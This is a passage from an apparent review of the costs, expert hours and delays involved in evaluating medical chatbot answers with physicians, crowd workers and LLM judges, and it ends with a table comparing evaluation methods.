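In the physicians' sample from the earlier example, 26 of the 46 answers that the judge flagged were wrong, compared with 10 of the 354 that it passed. The expected error, √(p(1 − p)), is 0.50 for flagged answers and 0.17 for the rest, so physicians should read flagged answers at three times the rate. The company would then need about 206 physician labels, 58 on flagged answers and 148 on the others, plus 8,700 judge labels. This would cost about $10,500, or $2,700 less than random selection.

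Varying the share of expert labels between groups of outputs saves less when the judge is about equally reliable on every group. Kim calculates that it saves up to 12.9% of expert labels when r² is 0.8 for one group and 0.1 for another, but little more than 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

In the main test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the active method estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena. It reached a typical error of five percentage points for about 40% of the cost of using only the expensive rater. However, the expensive rater was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a small model trained to predict Gemini's choices. A physician's labels would probably be harder to predict. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing answers actively was little better than choosing them at random, though both methods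 beat using human labels alone.

Evaluators also need to know the judge's errors before they can use the method. Angelopoulos and colleagues either took the settings from comparisons of other models or used 200 expensive labels to learn them. Those 200 labels still count towards the estimate, but in the chatbot example they would make up nearly all of the 206. The company would therefore benefit mainly in later evaluations, if the judge behaves similarly on the next model.

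A simpler option uses the confidence a model reports in its answers, which costs almost nothing to collect. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, about the same as from labelling 250 randomly chosen answers. Sampling equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in one group.

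### Costs outside the formula

Costs that rise with every expert label, such as intermediaries' fees and the cost of settling disagreements between physicians, make a cheap rater more worthwhile. For *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese version of the HealthBench rubrics, two physicians judged the same 911 items and disagreed on 24% of them, which a further group then had to settle (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026). If the company pays two physicians for every answer and a third physician for a quarter of them, a label costs about $112, and using the judge would save more than $15,000 instead of $6,800.

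Fixed costs reduce the savings from using a judge. A hundred labels for improving the judge, separate from those used to correct it, would cost $5,000. If software and staff time cost another $10,000, the judge would not pay for itself until the third evaluation.

The company has to recruit and train crowd workers and test them with check items. If check items make up a fifth of the work, as they did in the study of drug names by Zhai and colleagues, the company pays for about 400 extra crowd labels. Physicians also have to label the check items. These should be separate from the answers used for the correction, because workers who pass a test on certain answers will look more accurate on those answers than on others. With 50 check items, the extra cost is about $2,900, or more than 40% of what the company saves by using a crowd.

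Finding suitable answers can cost more than labelling them. Choi and colleagues leave the cost of finding answers out of their calculations and assume that the evaluator can obtain as many correct and wrong ones as the correction needs. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, a physician would have to read about 1,000 random answers, at a cost of $50,000, to find 100 wrong ones.

Much of the work must be repeated for every new model. In *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers compared models' advice with advice from people on Reddit. Three workers rated each piece of advice for a total of $1.86, so testing one model on 200 situations cost roughly $400. Each round used situations posted in the previous two weeks, so earlier ratings could not be reused. Producing the answers also costs money. Wu and colleagues cite $9,337 in fees for running one model through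 HELM, a large set of tests. Ranking methods can reduce this cost by avoiding expensive models, and in simulations by Sargent and colleagues they reduced it by up to 53%.

Several models can share one set of expert labels if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that with sharing, the best ratio of expert to cheap labels rises with the square root of the number of models. With four models, the evaluator should buy twice as many expert labels per judged answer as with one, and split their cost across the four. But Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed that sharing is risky.

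*Causal Judge Evaluation* also reports ranking systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer, with GPT-5 rather than a person as the expert. Having GPT-5 label only a random sample would also have been far cheaper than labelling every answer, so only part of the saving comes from using the judge.

Rubrics also need maintenance. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were defects in the original HealthBench criteria, such as a criterion that deducted points for good first-aid advice. Criteria can also become outdated when medical guidelines change, and then penalise correct answers.

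### What studies have measured

Few studies report how much time or money their methods took. In one of the most recent studies, Hisada and colleagues spent about 80 physician-hours and ¥860,000 adapting 80 health consultations and their rubrics to Japan. A language model wrote the first drafts. The plan allowed 30 minutes per case for a specialist to choose and revise criteria, and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. Specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, yet each case took about an hour of physician time.

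The automated grader made about 7,300 judgements an hour, enough to grade roughly 560 answers on 13 criteria each. At that speed, 10,000 answers would take about 18 hours. The grader's macro-F1 against the physicians' settled verdicts was 0.851, compared with 0.756 between individual physicians. This comparison gives the grader an advantage, because settled verdicts contain fewer individual mistakes than a single physician's verdicts.

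Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used 100 human labels and 8,400 labels from an LLM judge to rank three versions of a shopping search system. The human labels took domain experts two hours. A live test confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The judge's uncorrected labels could not separate the three versions.

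Divekar also measured how much a more expensive judge improves precision. With 30 human labels on a public search dataset, Claude 3 Sonnet cost $946 and reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, while Claude 3 Haiku cost $79 and reduced it to 3.86. Using Sonnet was therefore equivalent to adding about 18 human labels at $51 each, and using Haiku to adding about 10 at $8 each. Both judges labelled 60,000 searches, but labelling 3,000 gave nearly the same precision. For 3,000 searches, Sonnet would have cost about $47, or less than $3 per human label saved.

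*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds for five cents, while physicians took about ten minutes. The median score from seven runs of o3-mini agreed closely with the median score from seven physicians (an intraclass correlation of 0.818), so that level of agreement cost about 35 cents a summary. A single physician's scores would be noisier than the median of seven.

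Judges do much worse on some other tasks. In *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests, the intraclass correlation between a panel of models and clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. By contrast, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge sorting real answers to surgical patients into four categories agreed with physicians on 93.1% of them (a kappa of 0.852).

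### Hours of work and days of waiting

Fewer hours of expert work do not always mean an earlier result. At 20 minutes a label, the 400 labels needed from physicians working alone take 133 hours, and the 260 used with the judge take 87. Combining physicians with the crowd takes 77 physician-hours and 107 hours of crowd work, the most labour in total. If ten physicians each have four hours a week available, their labelling takes about 3.3 weeks without help, 2.2 with the judge and 1.9 with the crowd.

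*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* illustrates the difference between labour and elapsed time. Five breast surgeons spent about 1,025 hours over seven months extracting data from 1,336 patients' records. With a language model, two physicians processed 1,734 records in 96 hours over 12 days. The manual review took seven months partly because each surgeon worked on it for only about seven hours a week. They could have finished in a little over five weeks working full time. The task was data extraction, so the hours saved may not carry over to judging chatbot answers.

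A crowd can also take longer than an expert. The lung ultrasound game ran for eight days, although one expert could have labelled the clips in about ten hours.

Choosing each batch of items only after the previous batch has been labelled adds a further delay. Suppose that assigning each batch, chasing late responses and checking the results takes three days on top of the reading time. A single batch of 260 labels from the ten physicians would take about 18 days. A method that needed a quarter fewer labels but split them into ten successive batches would take about 41 days.

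Wu and colleagues' method updates its predictions after every answer, which is practical when a program marks the answers in seconds but not when a physician replies the next day. Selection rules fixed in advance avoid this wait. Liu and colleagues' grouping method, which needed 22.9% fewer labels on average, can send out all the items to be labelled in one batch. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can do the same if its settings come from earlier models, but it needs two rounds if it has to learn them first.

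### Methods compared

The studies in this table cover different tasks and measure accuracy in different ways, so readers cannot use the figures to rank the methods. "Not measured" means that evidence is missing.

| Method and study | Purpose | Accuracy against expert review | Expert time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expert review (Croxford and colleagues; *MedHELM*) | Label every output | Clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43 (*MedHELM*) | About 10 minutes per summary (Croxford) | Not measured |
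| Crowd vote (Jain and colleagues) | Label every output | 80.6% correct, against trained fact-checkers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Annotation game (Duggan and colleagues) | Label every item | 87.9% correct; average expert 85.0% | About 5 hours for training labels | 8 days |
| Choosing outputs by group (Liu and colleagues) | Estimate an average | Same precision with 22.9% fewer labels | Not measured | Not measured |
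| Active evaluation (Angelopoulos and colleagues) | Estimate an average | Same precision at about 40% of the cost, against a stronger model | Not measured | Not measured |
| Judge alone (Croxford and colleagues) | Score every output | 0.818 (intraclass correlation) | Not measured for set-up | 22 seconds per run |
| Judge corrected by human labels (Divekar) | Rank systems | Ranking confirmed by a live test | 2 hours | Not measured |
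| Rubric with automated grader (Hisada and colleagues) | Grade answers to fixed questions | Macro-F1 of 0.851; physicians 0.756 | About 80 hours for 80 cases | About 7,300 judgements an hour, once written |
| Routing by confidence (Jain and colleagues) | Label every output | 89.3% correct; judge alone 87.7% | Not measured; raters were not experts | Not measured |
| Simulated users (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | Find failures | Judge correlated with a doctor at 0.49; two doctors at 0.41 | About 11 hours | Not measured |
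| Critic model (McAleese and colleagues) | Help raters find faults | Raters preferred its critiques to human ones for 63% of natural errors | Not measured | Not measured |
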